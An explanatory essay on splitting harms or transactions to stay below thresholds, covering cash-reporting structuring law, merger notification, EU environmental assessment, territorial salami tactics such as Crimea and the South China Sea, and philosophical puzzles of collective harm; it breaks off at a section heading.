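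Blackmun predicted that the ruling would make most structuring prosecutions difficult or impossible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* reports that prosecutors had to drop many pending cases and that people already convicted flooded the courts with petitions. But prosecutors dropped those cases mainly because investigators had finished their work without looking for evidence that the suspects knew the law. The ruling was in force for only about eight months, so it is unclear how hard new cases would have been. In September 1994 Congress gave the structuring offence its own penalty and left out the word "willfully". According to the department's *Sample Instruction*, prosecutors have since had to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements.

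### Adding up, asking why, and suspicion

The reporting system now has two main defences against splitting. The first is an aggregation rule, which adds related acts together before comparing the total with the threshold. A bank must add up a customer's cash transactions over one business day and report the total if it exceeds $10,000. The second is a purpose test, which penalises anyone who arranged transactions to stay below the threshold.

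| What the customer does | Does the bank report it as a large cash transaction? | Has the customer committed structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits $18,000 at once | Yes | No |
| Deposits $9,000 in the morning and $9,000 in the afternoon at the same bank | Yes | Only if the split was meant to avoid the report |
| Deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday to avoid a report | No | Yes |
| Makes the same two deposits because the shop takes in $9,000 a day | No | No |

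The aggregation rule doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so a bank's computer can apply it. Its weakness is that it covers only one day at a time. A rule that added up a whole week would catch the split between Monday and Tuesday, but it would also cover any shop that deposits $2,100 a day, five days a week. The purpose test has no time limit. It can separate the last two rows of the table, where the deposits look identical, but only if investigators can establish why the customer split the money.

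The suspicious-activity report backs up both. A bank must file one when a transaction looks as if it may involve money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* gives the minimum amount for most cases at banks as $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and whether the bank can identify a suspect, with no minimum for abuse by bank insiders. Above those amounts, filing depends on the judgement of the bank's staff. A customer can work out how to stay under $10,000 but cannot be sure what staff will find odd, and a run of $9,500 deposits is an obvious candidate.

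### Seizures from people with legal money

The 1994 amendment made structuring easier to prove, whether or not the money came from crime. The government could also use civil forfeiture, which was faster than prosecution. Civil forfeiture lets the government take property by showing that it was probably involved in an offence, without convicting the owner.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined how the agency's criminal investigators used this tool in 2012–2014. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) covers a random sample of cases in which structuring was the main ground for seizure. TIGTA could establish where the money came from in 278 of them. In 252 of those, or 91 percent, it found no sign of an illegal source or of any crime other than structuring and, in 21 cases, tax violations.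 In the 231 cases without tax violations, the owners forfeited $17.1 million. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations.

TIGTA found that investigators mostly inferred a violation from the pattern of transactions, seized the money, and then interviewed the owner, usually on the same day and before the owner knew about the seizure. The purpose test was supposed to protect people with innocent reasons, but for 43 of the 54 owners who gave realistic explanations, the auditors found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanation. Only one owner in the 252 cases involving legal money took the dispute to a judge's decision, and she won because the government had filed its case too late. State and local agencies that helped with a case could claim a share of the proceeds, and they received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million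 forfeited in structuring cases in fiscal years 2012 to 2015.

These figures cover civil seizures for structuring, and drug traffickers who split deposits may well have faced other charges, so the figures do not show that nine in ten people who structure deposits are honest. Money from a legal source may also have gone untaxed. TIGTA thought that many of the patterns might indicate tax avoidance, and noted that the IRS had generally not referred the cases for audit. But it concluded that the programme had strayed from its stated goal of disrupting criminal enterprises.

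The IRS had changed its policy before the audit appeared. In October 2014 it stopped seizing money from legal sources in structuring cases unless the circumstances were exceptional, and in March 2015 the Justice Department adopted a similar policy. The number of investigations leading to such seizures was already falling, from 241 in fiscal 2012 to 171 in 2014, and it dropped to 22 in 2015. From June 2016 the IRS wrote to people who had lost money in earlier cases and invited them to ask for it back. Money Laundering News (2017) reported that members of Congress had reintroduced a bill to write the limit into law, and in 2019 Congress enacted the limit as part of the Taxpayer First Act. Structuring legal money is still an offence, but the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner split it to conceal another crime.

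### Moving the line

The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since the early 1970s, while prices have risen nearly eightfold, according to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025). Banks now have to report far more ordinary transactions than they did at first. ABA Banking Journal (2025) describes matching Senate and House bills, backed by the American Bankers Association, that would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The House version passed its committee 30 to 24, according to Independent Banker's *ICBA-supported reg relief bills advance* (2026). In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the same committee that his department was working on higher thresholds that would take account of how long a bank had known a customer.

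Along the Mexican border the government has done the opposite. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) can impose temporary reporting rules on a chosen area for up to 180 days at a time. RegReport's *FinCEN order ramps up CTR filing by money services businesses* (2025) covers the first order, which set a threshold of $200 for money services businesses, such as check cashers and money transmitters, in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas. *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold* reports that six months later officials raised the threshold to $1,000 and extended the order to whole counties, partly to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses". FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a renewal in March 2026 for parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas. The current order, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping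 and Reporting Requirements* (2026), runs from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027 and lists ZIP codes in Texas and New Mexico. Some Texas businesses are exempt for now because courts have blocked the government from applying the original order to them.

The threshold determines how much work splitting takes. Someone who wants to deposit $100,000 in amounts 5 percent below the threshold needs 106 deposits if it is $1,000, 11 if it is $10,000 and 4 if it is $30,000. A low threshold makes splitting tedious and easier to notice, but it also produces reports on many people sending wages home. A high threshold makes splitting easier and harder to notice, but it produces fewer reports on such people and removes the temptation to split for many honest customers. Ginsburg's shopkeeper, with $19,000 a week, could make one deposit under a $30,000 threshold without any report.

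The structuring offence also applies to the temporary orders, so splitting $1,500 into two payments to avoid a border report is a crime. FinCEN encourages businesses to file suspicious-activity reports on customers who do this. But a customer can avoid the report without splitting the cash by taking it to a business outside the listed ZIP codes.

### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Lawyers call it avoidance when people arrange their affairs so that a rule does not apply to them, and evasion when people break a rule that does apply, usually by hiding something. Avoision covers the disputed cases between the two. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, used the word in the title of a 1979 book on tax, and lawyers have since applied it well beyond tax, including to the EU's AI Act.

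Ginsburg's main example of innocent splitting came from the 1873 Supreme Court case *United States v. Isham*. The law put a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more, and the justices accepted that a person could lawfully avoid it by writing two $10 checks. She also mentioned taxpayers who gave $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day, because the first $10,000 given to each person in a year did not count as a taxable gift.

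Blackmun thought both comparisons missed the point. Tax law uses thresholds throughout to steer behaviour, so responding to them does not defeat its purpose. The cash threshold exists to give the government information, and a customer who splits a deposit withholds all of it. Blackmun's distinction is sound within limits. A legislature that taxes $20 checks has chosen not to tax $10 checks, while the government would want to know about $18,000 in cash whether it arrives in one deposit or two.

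Banks report large cash deposits to help investigators find crime. A shopkeeper who splits up money she has earned legally and paid tax on prevents a report that would have led nowhere. Her deposits stay under the threshold, but she is not hiding the harm it is meant to detect. The best argument for forbidding her to split them is that investigators cannot know which reports lead nowhere until they have them, and that splitting stops being a useful sign of crime if honest people do it too. That makes splitting clean money a minor wrong, like failing to return a census form, and hardly justifies confiscating the whole account.

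In *Ill-Gotten Gains*, a 1996 book on avoision, the legal scholar Leo Katz defends some of these manoeuvres on different grounds. He argues that in ordinary morality, as in law, how people bring about a result matters as well as the result itself. On this view, someone who reaches a forbidden-looking result by a permitted route has not necessarily cheated. His argument is strongest for rules about how people must treat each other. It seems weaker for a reporting threshold, which is set for administrative convenience, since hardly anyone thinks it matters morally whether money arrives on one day or two.

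### Small acquisitions that add up

A series of company mergers can do harm in total even when no one has split up a larger deal. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the US antitrust agencies before completing deals above a certain size. To prevent splitting, the act's rules make a buyer add shares it already holds in a target company to those it is about to buy, and officials disregard any device the parties adopt to avoid filing. But when a chain buys twenty small clinics from twenty owners, the purchases really are separate, so neither rule applies, even if the chain ends up owning every clinic in town.

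Congress raised the size threshold for merger notifications from $15 million to $50 million from February 2001. The antitrust agencies received about 4,900 notifications in the 2000 fiscal year and about 1,200 in 2002, although the end of a merger boom accounts for some of the fall. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann compared deals that had just become exempt with larger ones that still required notice. Among the newly exempt deals, enforcement fell almost to zero and mergers between direct competitors rose sharply. He found no similar rise among the larger deals or among exempt mergers between companies in different industries. A general change in the economy is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would have affected the other groups too. The pattern suggests that many companies had been avoiding deals they expected the agencies to question.

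Wollmann then examined the effects on patients in *How to Get Away with Merger*, a 2020 working paper covering two decades of takeovers of US kidney dialysis facilities. There were several thousand takeovers, about half of them small enough to be exempt from notification. When a chain had to notify the agencies of a deal that would reduce local competition, they usually made it sell the overlapping facilities, but similar exempt deals almost always went through. Quality of care fell after these exempt deals, with more patients going to hospital and fewer surviving. Each exempt deal may have involved only a few clinics, but together they had a large effect on the national industry.

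The US agencies responded in their 2023 Merger Guidelines that they may examine a whole series of mergers when reviewing one that is part of it. The Federal Trade Commission also sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners that year, alleging that it had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas, one after another, and then raised prices. In 2024 a federal judge let the case against the company proceed but dismissed the claims against the private equity firm that had set it up. The agencies can sue over a series of deals without a new threshold, but by then the buyer has merged the practices, and they have to prove their case years later. The guidelines do not fix this, because the agencies still receive no notice of the small deals.

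From 2021 the European Commission tried to solve the problem with discretion, inviting member states to refer mergers to it even when the deals fell below national thresholds. It used this route to block the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a maker of cancer tests. In September 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no such power. The court reasoned that companies must be able to tell in advance whether they need approval, and that thresholds serve this purpose.

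### Projects and transactions in pieces

The same court has been much less protective of thresholds in environmental law. A 1985 EU directive requires an assessment before projects likely to have significant effects on the environment can begin, and for many kinds of project it lets each country set thresholds. Ireland required an assessment for peat extraction only at 50 hectares or more. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the Court noted that no peat project there had ever undergone an assessment, although small-scale extraction had become industrial and was steadily destroying valuable bogs. It ruled that a country breaks the directive if its thresholds ignore cumulative effects and so let projects that together do significant damage all escape assessment. It added that nobody may get round the directive by splitting projects.

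In 2004 the Court rejected Spain's argument that about 13 kilometres of new railway track did not need assessment as a long-distance line. The track was part of a much longer line along the Mediterranean coast, and accepting the argument would have let any government avoid assessment by building a railway in short sections. In 2008 the Court applied the same reasoning to Madrid's M-30 ring road, which the city had rebuilt as a set of separate projects.

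The Court does not need evidence that anyone split a project to avoid an assessment. In a 2009 case, a power line from Italy ran for only about seven kilometres inside Austria, where the threshold was 15 kilometres. Nobody had split the line to avoid an assessment, but the Court still required Austria to assess its section because the whole line was well over the threshold. The Irish peat extractors had no joint plan either. Judging projects by their total effect catches harm that nobody planned, as adding up the years would for the plant with leaking seals. But it also creates uncertainty, because officials have to decide which projects belong together, and a developer with a small bog may need an assessment because of digging that other people did years earlier.

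Under the step-transaction doctrine in US tax law, judges may treat a series of formally separate steps as a single transaction and tax it accordingly. They use three tests to decide. Under the narrowest, they combine two steps only if the parties were already bound to take the second when they took the first. Under another, they combine steps that would have been pointless without each other. Under the broadest, they combine steps that the parties intended from the start as parts of one plan to reach a particular result.

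A closely related principle, that tax follows the substance of a deal and not its form, shows where these limits fall. Someone who gives a relative $10,000 in December and $10,000 in January pays no gift tax, because Congress chose to count gifts by the calendar year. In *Heyen v. United States* (1991), a woman gave blocks of stock, each small enough to be tax-free, to more than two dozen people, and nearly all of them passed the stock on to members of her family. The court treated the stock as gifts to the family and upheld the tax. Investigators could trace the stock to her relatives, which is much easier than proving a depositor's intent. But none of the three step-transaction tests would have treated the Irish peat projects as one, because the extractors had no common plan.

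## Salami tactics between states

European judges can treat thirteen kilometres of railway as part of a longer line because the government building it has to obey them. Nobody has comparable power over rival states. A country that loses a reef or a border village has to decide for itself whether the loss justifies a response, and then face the consequences of responding. A rival using salami tactics keeps each loss small so that a response seems not to be worth those consequences.

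### Where the term comes from

Mátyás Rákosi led Hungary's Communists after the Second World War. In the 1945 election they won 17 percent of the vote, against 57 percent for the Smallholders' Party. With the Soviet army in the country, the Communists broke up the Smallholders in stages. They denounced the party's right wing as fascist until the other members expelled it, then did the same to the centre and to the more independent members of the left, leaving only people willing to work with the Communists. Rákosi compared this to cutting slices of salami, although the historian Norman Stone thought one of Rákosi's opponents may have coined the phrase.

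The American economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In the chapter "The Art of Commitment", he describes a child whose parent has told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, and then he wades a little deeper each time, until the parent is shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

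Schelling thought most commitments were vulnerable to salami tactics because nobody can define them in full detail. No country goes to war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border, so even a firm promise to fight doesn't cover minor trespasses, and usually nobody knows exactly where the limit lies. A rival can test the limit by flying a plane across the border. If the defender protests, the rival can say the pilot was lost. If it doesn't, the flights continue and become normal. The defender then loses some control of its airspace, and other states have less reason to believe its remaining promises.

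In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) imagines how the Soviet Union might have used salami tactics to take West Berlin. The Soviets send military advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the East Germans, then a division to calm the border after some staged incidents, and then they close the road to the city. At each step, the Americans can conclude that this isn't the invasion they promised to resist.

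### What counts as salami tactics

The political scientist Richard Maass found that writers had mostly used the term "salami tactics" loosely, and in *Salami Tactics* (2021) he gives it four defining features. The two sides are long-standing rivals who treat one side's gain as the other's loss. The gains come by fait accompli, a change made without the other side's consent, which that side must then accept or try to reverse. Each gain is limited, so that the state making it expects no major retaliation. Finally, there is a prospect of repetition, though it doesn't have to happen, because Maass is defining a policy and not its result. A state that takes one slice, meets resistance and gives up has still used salami tactics.

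Salami tactics, unlike a single land grab, involve rivalry and the prospect of repetition. Maass excludes isolated episodes such as Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh. Van Jackson's *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (2016) similarly distinguishes gradual from decisive faits accomplis. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal in one decisive act in 1956, and probably did not intend to provoke the Israeli invasion that followed.

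"Gray-zone conflict" is a broader term for hostile acts between peace and war, such as cyberattacks, propaganda or harassment by coast guards. It describes the methods a state uses, while "salami tactics" describes how its gains add up. A coast guard that slowly pushes another country's fishermen off a reef fits both terms. Spreading false stories before a foreign election may gain a state nothing that could accumulate, in which case it is only gray-zone conflict. Salami tactics can also involve uniformed soldiers. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson led an American force of more than 1,000 men into Spanish Florida and captured forts there, a few years after the United States had annexed other pieces of the territory.

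### When accepting a slice makes sense

In Maass's model, a state decides whether to seize something, and its rival decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate. The seizure transfers influence i from the rival to the state, and the rival expects further losses x if it accepts. Retaliating lowers the rival's payoff by r and has a probability v of reversing the seizure, which would also prevent the further losses.

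Accepting therefore costs i + x, while retaliating costs r + (1 − v)(i + x) on average. Accepting is cheaper when

r > v(i + x).

Suppose, with invented figures, that r is 10 and v is 0.5.

| What the rival faces | i | x | v(i + x) | Rival's response when r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seizure of 20 | 20 | 4 | 12 | Retaliates |
| Any one of ten seizures of 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Accepts |
| A first seizure of 2, with ten more expected | 2 | 20 | 11 | Retaliates |

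The rival would fight to avoid losing 20 at once, but it gives up the same 20 in ten slices without fighting. The rival loses 10 by retaliating whatever the size of the slice, while the amount it can save shrinks with the slice. The third row shows that the rival's expectations can prevent this. If it expects ten more slices, the first is worth fighting over. If it expects only nine more, x is 18 and the two sides of the inequality are equal, so it could either fight or give in.

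The inequality also implies that the rival accepts any seizure below a threshold of r/v − x, which is 16 when x is 4. An aggressor that knew this could take the whole 20 in two slices of 10. In practice it has reasons to take smaller slices. Nobody outside the rival's government knows r, v or x very well, and a large seizure would probably alarm the rival and raise x, which lowers the threshold for the next one. Once x reaches 20, the threshold is zero and the rival will fight over any seizure.

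For the aggressor, let c be the cost of making the seizure, u the punishment it would suffer, and xₛ the further gains it hopes for. If it is sure that the rival will accept, it goes ahead when i + xₛ > c. If it is sure that the rival will retaliate, it may still go ahead if (1 − v)(i + xₛ) > c + u. For example, suppose the seizure and its later gains are worth 30, and the rival has only a 10 percent chance of reversing it. If c is 5 and u is 15, the aggressor expects to gain 27 and lose 20, so the condition is met.

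From these inequalities Maass derives five conditions that make salami tactics attractive, and he proposes a remedy for each.

| Condition | In the model | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation is expensive for the rival | High r | Prepare cheaper responses, such as sanctions, cyber operations or a seizure elsewhere |
| The seizure is hard to undo | Low v | Fortify likely targets and detect seizures early, before the aggressor's control hardens |
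| The seizure is cheap to make | Low c | Make it expensive in advance, for example with stronger local defences |
| The rival does not fear further seizures | Low x | Watch for repeated seizures and keep up domestic support for resisting them |
| The aggressor expects further gains | High xₛ | Signal clearly and consistently, and hold states responsible for the groups they sponsor |

A single remedy may not be enough to make a rival retaliate against a thin slice. In the example, with a slice of 2 and x at 4, retaliating is worth 3 to the rival, which would lose 10 by doing it. If the rival became certain of reversing the slice, retaliating would be worth 6, still less than 10. If it instead halved the loss to 5 but had only an even chance of success, it would still accept the slice, because 3 is less than 5. With both improvements it would retaliate, because 6 is more than 5.

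Schelling gives an example of easy retaliation. In June 1945 French troops occupied a province in northern Italy that France wanted to annex, and warned their allies that any attempt to remove them would be a hostile act. President Truman stopped supplies to the French army, which depended on them entirely, rather than sending soldiers, and the French withdrew. This worked because the United States happened to control something France could not do without, and rivals rarely have that kind of control over each other.

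Stationing troops in a threatened territory works by removing the option of a small attack. Slantchev explains that American soldiers in Europe could not have won a land war against the Soviet army, but overcoming them would have taken too much force for anyone to mistake the attack for a border incident. Slides that NSI (2018), an American research company, published for a talk by the political scientist Dan Altman recommend such tripwires as often the best way to deter faits accomplis. They also warn that deploying a tripwire can itself be a provocation, and that a clearly declared policy is "no panacea". Maass prefers troops who can mount a real defence, because soldiers who serve only as a tripwire still leave the defender to decide whether to start a larger war after the territory is lost.

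He concedes a difficulty with his remedies. Salami tactics usually target places the rival doesn't care much about, and a government that won't fight for a place may not want to spend money fortifying it either.

### How often states take territory by fait accompli

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, described international crises as contests between a challenger trying to take something unilaterally and a defender trying to block it. Earlier research had mainly treated them as contests of nerve, in which a state makes gains through threats that its opponent believes. Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016, according to *The National Interest*'s *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). Maass, citing the same research, reports that states were about nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by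 coercive threat, which implies that threats succeeded only a dozen or so times in a century.

States often started a war and then occupied land before 1945, but now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid war. Altman's book *Taking Territory* uses data on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024 and, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), finds that large conquests have become rarer while small seizures have continued.

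These figures count individual seizures, so five by one state from the same neighbour add as much to the total as five unrelated ones. The count therefore shows that faits accomplis are common, but not how many belong to a series. The nine-to-one ratio may also be too high if governments sometimes give in to private threats that historians never hear about, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the result.

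### Russia in Georgia and Ukraine

Abkhazia and South Ossetia broke away from Georgia in the early 1990s. Before 2008, Russia subsidised South Ossetia's budget, controlled its security forces and gave its inhabitants Russian passports. In August 2008, separatist attacks provoked Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, into attacking the region. Russia sent in its army, saying it was protecting its peacekeepers and citizens, and after five days of war it held both regions. The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but took no military action. Russian forces later moved border fences further into Georgia at night, a short distance each time.

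In February 2014 protesters in Ukraine brought down President Viktor Yanukovych, whom Russia had supported. Within days, soldiers in unmarked uniforms had set up checkpoints between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine and seized the regional parliament, airports and military bases. President Putin called them local self-defence groups, and only later admitted that Russian servicemen had backed them. Ukraine's fragile interim government told its forces not to resist, since fighting might have given Russia an excuse for a larger invasion. According to the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and most of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty.

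All five of Maass's conditions were present. Russia's nuclear weapons made military retaliation very dangerous for the United States, and reversing the takeover would have meant a war on ground Russia already held. Local sympathizers made the operations easier. Putin's talk of self-defence and self-determination gave foreign politicians who wanted to avoid a confrontation a justification they could cite, though it convinced few others.

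Crimea fits the definition less well than the moving fences in Georgia, because a peninsula with two million people is too large to be a thin slice. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, and Russia's prime minister estimated their cost by the end of 2015 at more than $100 billion, although falling oil prices damaged the economy in the same period. Maass explains the seizure with the part of his model in which the aggressor expects punishment and goes ahead anyway. On this reading, Putin valued securing the naval base at Sevastopol and stopping Ukraine's progress towards NATO more than he feared the penalties. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the idea that salami tactics avoid a response altogether. Russia stayed below the point at which the United States would fight, but accepted sanctions for crossing a lower one.

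When armed groups backed by Russia next seized towns in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk in spring 2014, Ukraine sent troops, and the fighting continued for years. In February 2022 Russia invaded the whole country and tried to take Kyiv. Ukraine fought back with full force, and Western governments sent far more weapons than they had been willing to send in 2014 and froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. The invasion was no longer a salami tactic. War on the Rocks, a national security website, similarly distinguishes seizing disputed land from conquering whole states.

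The model predicts the stronger response in 2022, because the rival stood to lose far more. But Ukraine had also spent eight years rebuilding its army, which raised its chance of reversing Russia's gains, and its allies had seen what followed their restraint in 2014. One case can't show which of these factors mattered most.

### The South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea, including waters near the Philippines. In 2012 Chinese ships took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef where Filipinos fish, after a two-month standoff in which nobody fired a shot. Over the next few years China built artificial islands on seven reefs in the Spratly archipelago, with runways on three. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China's sweeping claims had no legal basis, and China rejected the ruling.

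The 1951 defence treaty between the Philippines and the United States applies to an armed attack. At a security conference in Singapore in May 2024, Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said that a wilful act that killed a Filipino would be very close to an act of war and almost certainly a red line.

This trigger requires both a death and intent. Ramming a boat doesn't meet it unless somebody dies, and even then the other side can call the death an accident. Deaths are also a poor measure of what the Philippines is losing, because China could close an entire reef to Filipino fishermen without killing anyone, as it had already largely done at Scarborough Shoal.

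Less than three weeks after Marcos spoke, Chinese coast guard crews carrying knives and axes rammed and boarded Philippine navy boats taking supplies to a grounded warship at Second Thomas Shoal. A Filipino sailor lost a thumb. One senior Philippine official said it was probably a misunderstanding or an accident. The defence secretary contradicted him, and Marcos concluded that the act was deliberate but not an armed attack. That August, a Chinese coast guard ship and the Philippine coast guard's *Teresa Magbanua* collided at Sabina Shoal, and each side accused the other of ramming. In October 2025, a Chinese ship rammed a Philippine fisheries vessel near Thitu Island.

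China has regularly used water cannon throughout. The Jakarta Post's *China fires water cannon on Philippine ship at Scarborough Shoal, Manila says* (2026) reported an indirect hit on a fisheries vessel on July 23, 2026. A day later, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Philippines Says Ship Hit by Chinese Water Cannon at Disputed Reef* (2026) described the third confrontation in a week, which occurred during an attempt to resupply Filipino fishermen at the same shoal while diplomats met in Manila. ABC News' *China forces fire water cannon at Philippine ships in South China Sea* (2026) reported that Chinese forces fired water cannon at two fisheries vessels.

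In December the two coast guards clashed in a different area, north of Luzon and close to Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Philippines says China twice fired water cannon at ship* reported Manila's account that a Chinese ship crossed the bow of the *Teresa Magbanua* at least 11 times in under two hours and twice fired its water cannon to keep her away from a Chinese research vessel. The second time, the water hit her windows, but the crew were safe. China's coast guard described its actions as verbal warnings, "route control" and water cannon discharge, all of them lawful and "restrained". This description presents the episode as police work in Chinese waters, which repeats China's claim to those waters and makes the episode harder to call an armed attack.

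None of these confrontations killed anyone, but China was already using force short of killing before Marcos drew his line. Chinese water cannon injured Filipino sailors at Second Thomas Shoal in March 2024, two months before the speech. Economists make a similar check when they test for bunching, asking whether cases clustered just below a threshold before it existed. Marcos's line therefore did not cause the tactic, though China may have learned from it that the tactic was safe to continue. The older threshold of an armed attack may explain the tactic better, but it dates from the 1951 treaty, so there is no recent period without it to compare.

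China has not won every contest of this kind. The Philippines has found ways to resist that, like China's own tactics, stay below the point of armed conflict. It still keeps its grounded warship at Second Thomas Shoal, and in July 2024 the two governments reached an arrangement that has let supplies through. It also publishes videos of the clashes, which takes little effort and makes it harder for China to present each one as an isolated misunderstanding.

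### When slices meet resistance

Seizures that look safe to the state making them can start wars. In 1982 Argentina's military government landed troops on the Falkland Islands, expecting Britain to accept the loss, but Britain sent a fleet to take them back. According to the Dickey Center, Altman finds in his book that miscalculated faits accomplis have set off many of the wars since 1945. In slides from 2018, he ranked a Russian or Chinese miscalculation of this kind as probably the most likely route to war with either country. Schelling thought the Soviet Union made the same mistake in Cuba, gradually increasing its military presence until its missiles provoked an American blockade in 1962.

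A defender that recognises the series may still hesitate. Becker (2015), in *Incremental Escalation as a Cost-Avoidance Instrument in International Conflicts*, describes a state whose neighbour keeps violating its airspace. The flights eventually become too frequent to be accidents. But answering one flight with another looks petty, and a large response to the latest small violation can make the defender look like the aggressor to governments that missed the earlier ones. Saakashvili's assault in 2008 had this effect, since Russia could present its invasion as a reply. Foreign attention also fades as a slow conflict becomes familiar. So the defender's expected future losses, x in the model, can rise without leading it to resist, because the losses it expects from retaliating in front of an audience rise too.

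Schelling suggested that a defender with a reputation for occasionally overreacting might discourage probes. But defenders face a more basic difficulty in telling why an aggressor keeps each step small. It may be following a plan to take much more, waiting for opportunities, or content with what it has.

Documents indicate that the United States planned to take Florida in stages. It annexed the districts around Baton Rouge and Mobile between 1810 and 1813, and President Madison had instructed his agents to stir up revolt in West Florida first and then move on to the east. Russia's seizure of Crimea looks much less planned. Maass thinks that Yanukovych's fall surprised Putin, who would probably have preferred to keep him in power. Altman's book finds that many seizures owed more to a government's image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers than to any larger design. China's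 intentions are harder to judge because its internal records are closed, and its regular use of the same limited methods could come from either a plan or crews following standing orders.

Maass's definition covers both planned and opportunistic campaigns, which is sensible but makes the theory hard to test. He chose Florida and Russia because they fitted the model closely, and he notes that he did not examine cases in which states refrained from salami tactics. The two histories show how the five conditions can help an aggressor. Finding out how often those conditions lead to salami tactics would require studying rivals who had the same opportunities and did not take them.

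A defender may not need to know whether a rival is following a plan or taking opportunities as they arise. Guarding a reef well will deter both an opportunist and a planner who can't risk a fight. Waiting for proof of a plan won't stop either of them, since an opportunist has no plan to discover and a careful planner will hide one until most of the territory is taken.

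## Why a series of small harms can escape any response

A country that loses territory in small pieces may have a sensible reason to accept each loss and still end up with a combined loss it would have fought to prevent. Philosophers have studied the same pattern in cases that involve no rival or territory, and they disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong.

### The defender's argument

The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

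1. A step deserves a response only if the harm from that step outweighs the cost of responding.
2. No single step does that much harm.
3. Therefore no step ever deserves a response, even when the total harm is intolerable.

Suppose a man moves his garden fence 5 centimetres onto his neighbour's land every year for 30 years. Each strip is worth $200, and suing him would cost her $3,000, so each year she lets the strip go. In the end she has lost a strip 1.5 metres wide, worth $6,000.

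Whether she reasoned badly depends on what a lawsuit would achieve. If he would start again after each one, stopping him every year would cost $90,000, and she is right to give up the land. But if one lawsuit would settle the boundary permanently, premise one is false, because it counts only this year's strip and not the later ones the lawsuit would also save. Suing in the first year would then cost $3,000 and save $6,000. Maass's model of salami tactics includes expected later losses for the same reason.

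Even then, she can tell herself that she could sue next year and waiting costs only $200. That is true every year, but if the court won't return strips she has already let go, the lawsuit saves less the longer she waits. By year 16 only 15 strips are left to save, worth $3,000, exactly what the lawsuit costs. From year 17 the lawsuit costs more than it saves. In general, if each of n steps does harm h and one response costs c, this trap exists when h < c < nh. No single step does enough harm to justify a response, but one early response would have prevented more harm than it cost.

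The neighbour can at least work this out, because land has a price and she can measure each strip. The reasoning is harder to fault when each step is too small to notice and nobody can say which one makes the total too much.

### The self-torturer and the harmless torturers

The philosopher Warren Quinn invented a case of this kind in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (2012), a chapter first published by the early 1990s. A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may either leave the dial alone or turn it up one setting and receive $10,000. He may never turn it down.

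Every week he seems to have a good reason to turn the dial up, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. At setting 1000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. Nobody has tricked him, because at the start of each week he can try out any settings he likes before the dial goes back to where it was. Quinn thought most people resemble him in some way, such as those who like to eat but also care about their appearance.

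In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) divided the harm among many torturers instead. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who is already in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in severe pain. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks each is acting just as wrongly as in the Bad Old Days.

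A state that uses salami tactics resembles a torturer of the Bad Old Days, because it inflicts the whole series of harms itself and is plainly responsible for the total. The Irish peat extractors, whose separate projects together destroyed valuable bogs, are closer to the Harmless Torturers. The defender is most like the self-torturer. Each time it accepts a slice, it avoids the burden of responding, much as he collects his $10,000, and it can't easily go back.

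Parfit explains what the Harmless Torturers do wrong by arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, objects that this leaves open who belongs to the set. Each torturer can say that his act makes no difference and so isn't part of what causes the harm.

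Harm spread over many victims also raises the question of how much force a response may use. In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) suggests that someone who would otherwise inflict a tiny harm on each of many people seems, in some cases, to be liable to be killed in their defence. If so, premise one has to count the harm to all the victims of a step together, since no single victim would lose enough to justify such force.

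### Judging the policy instead of the step

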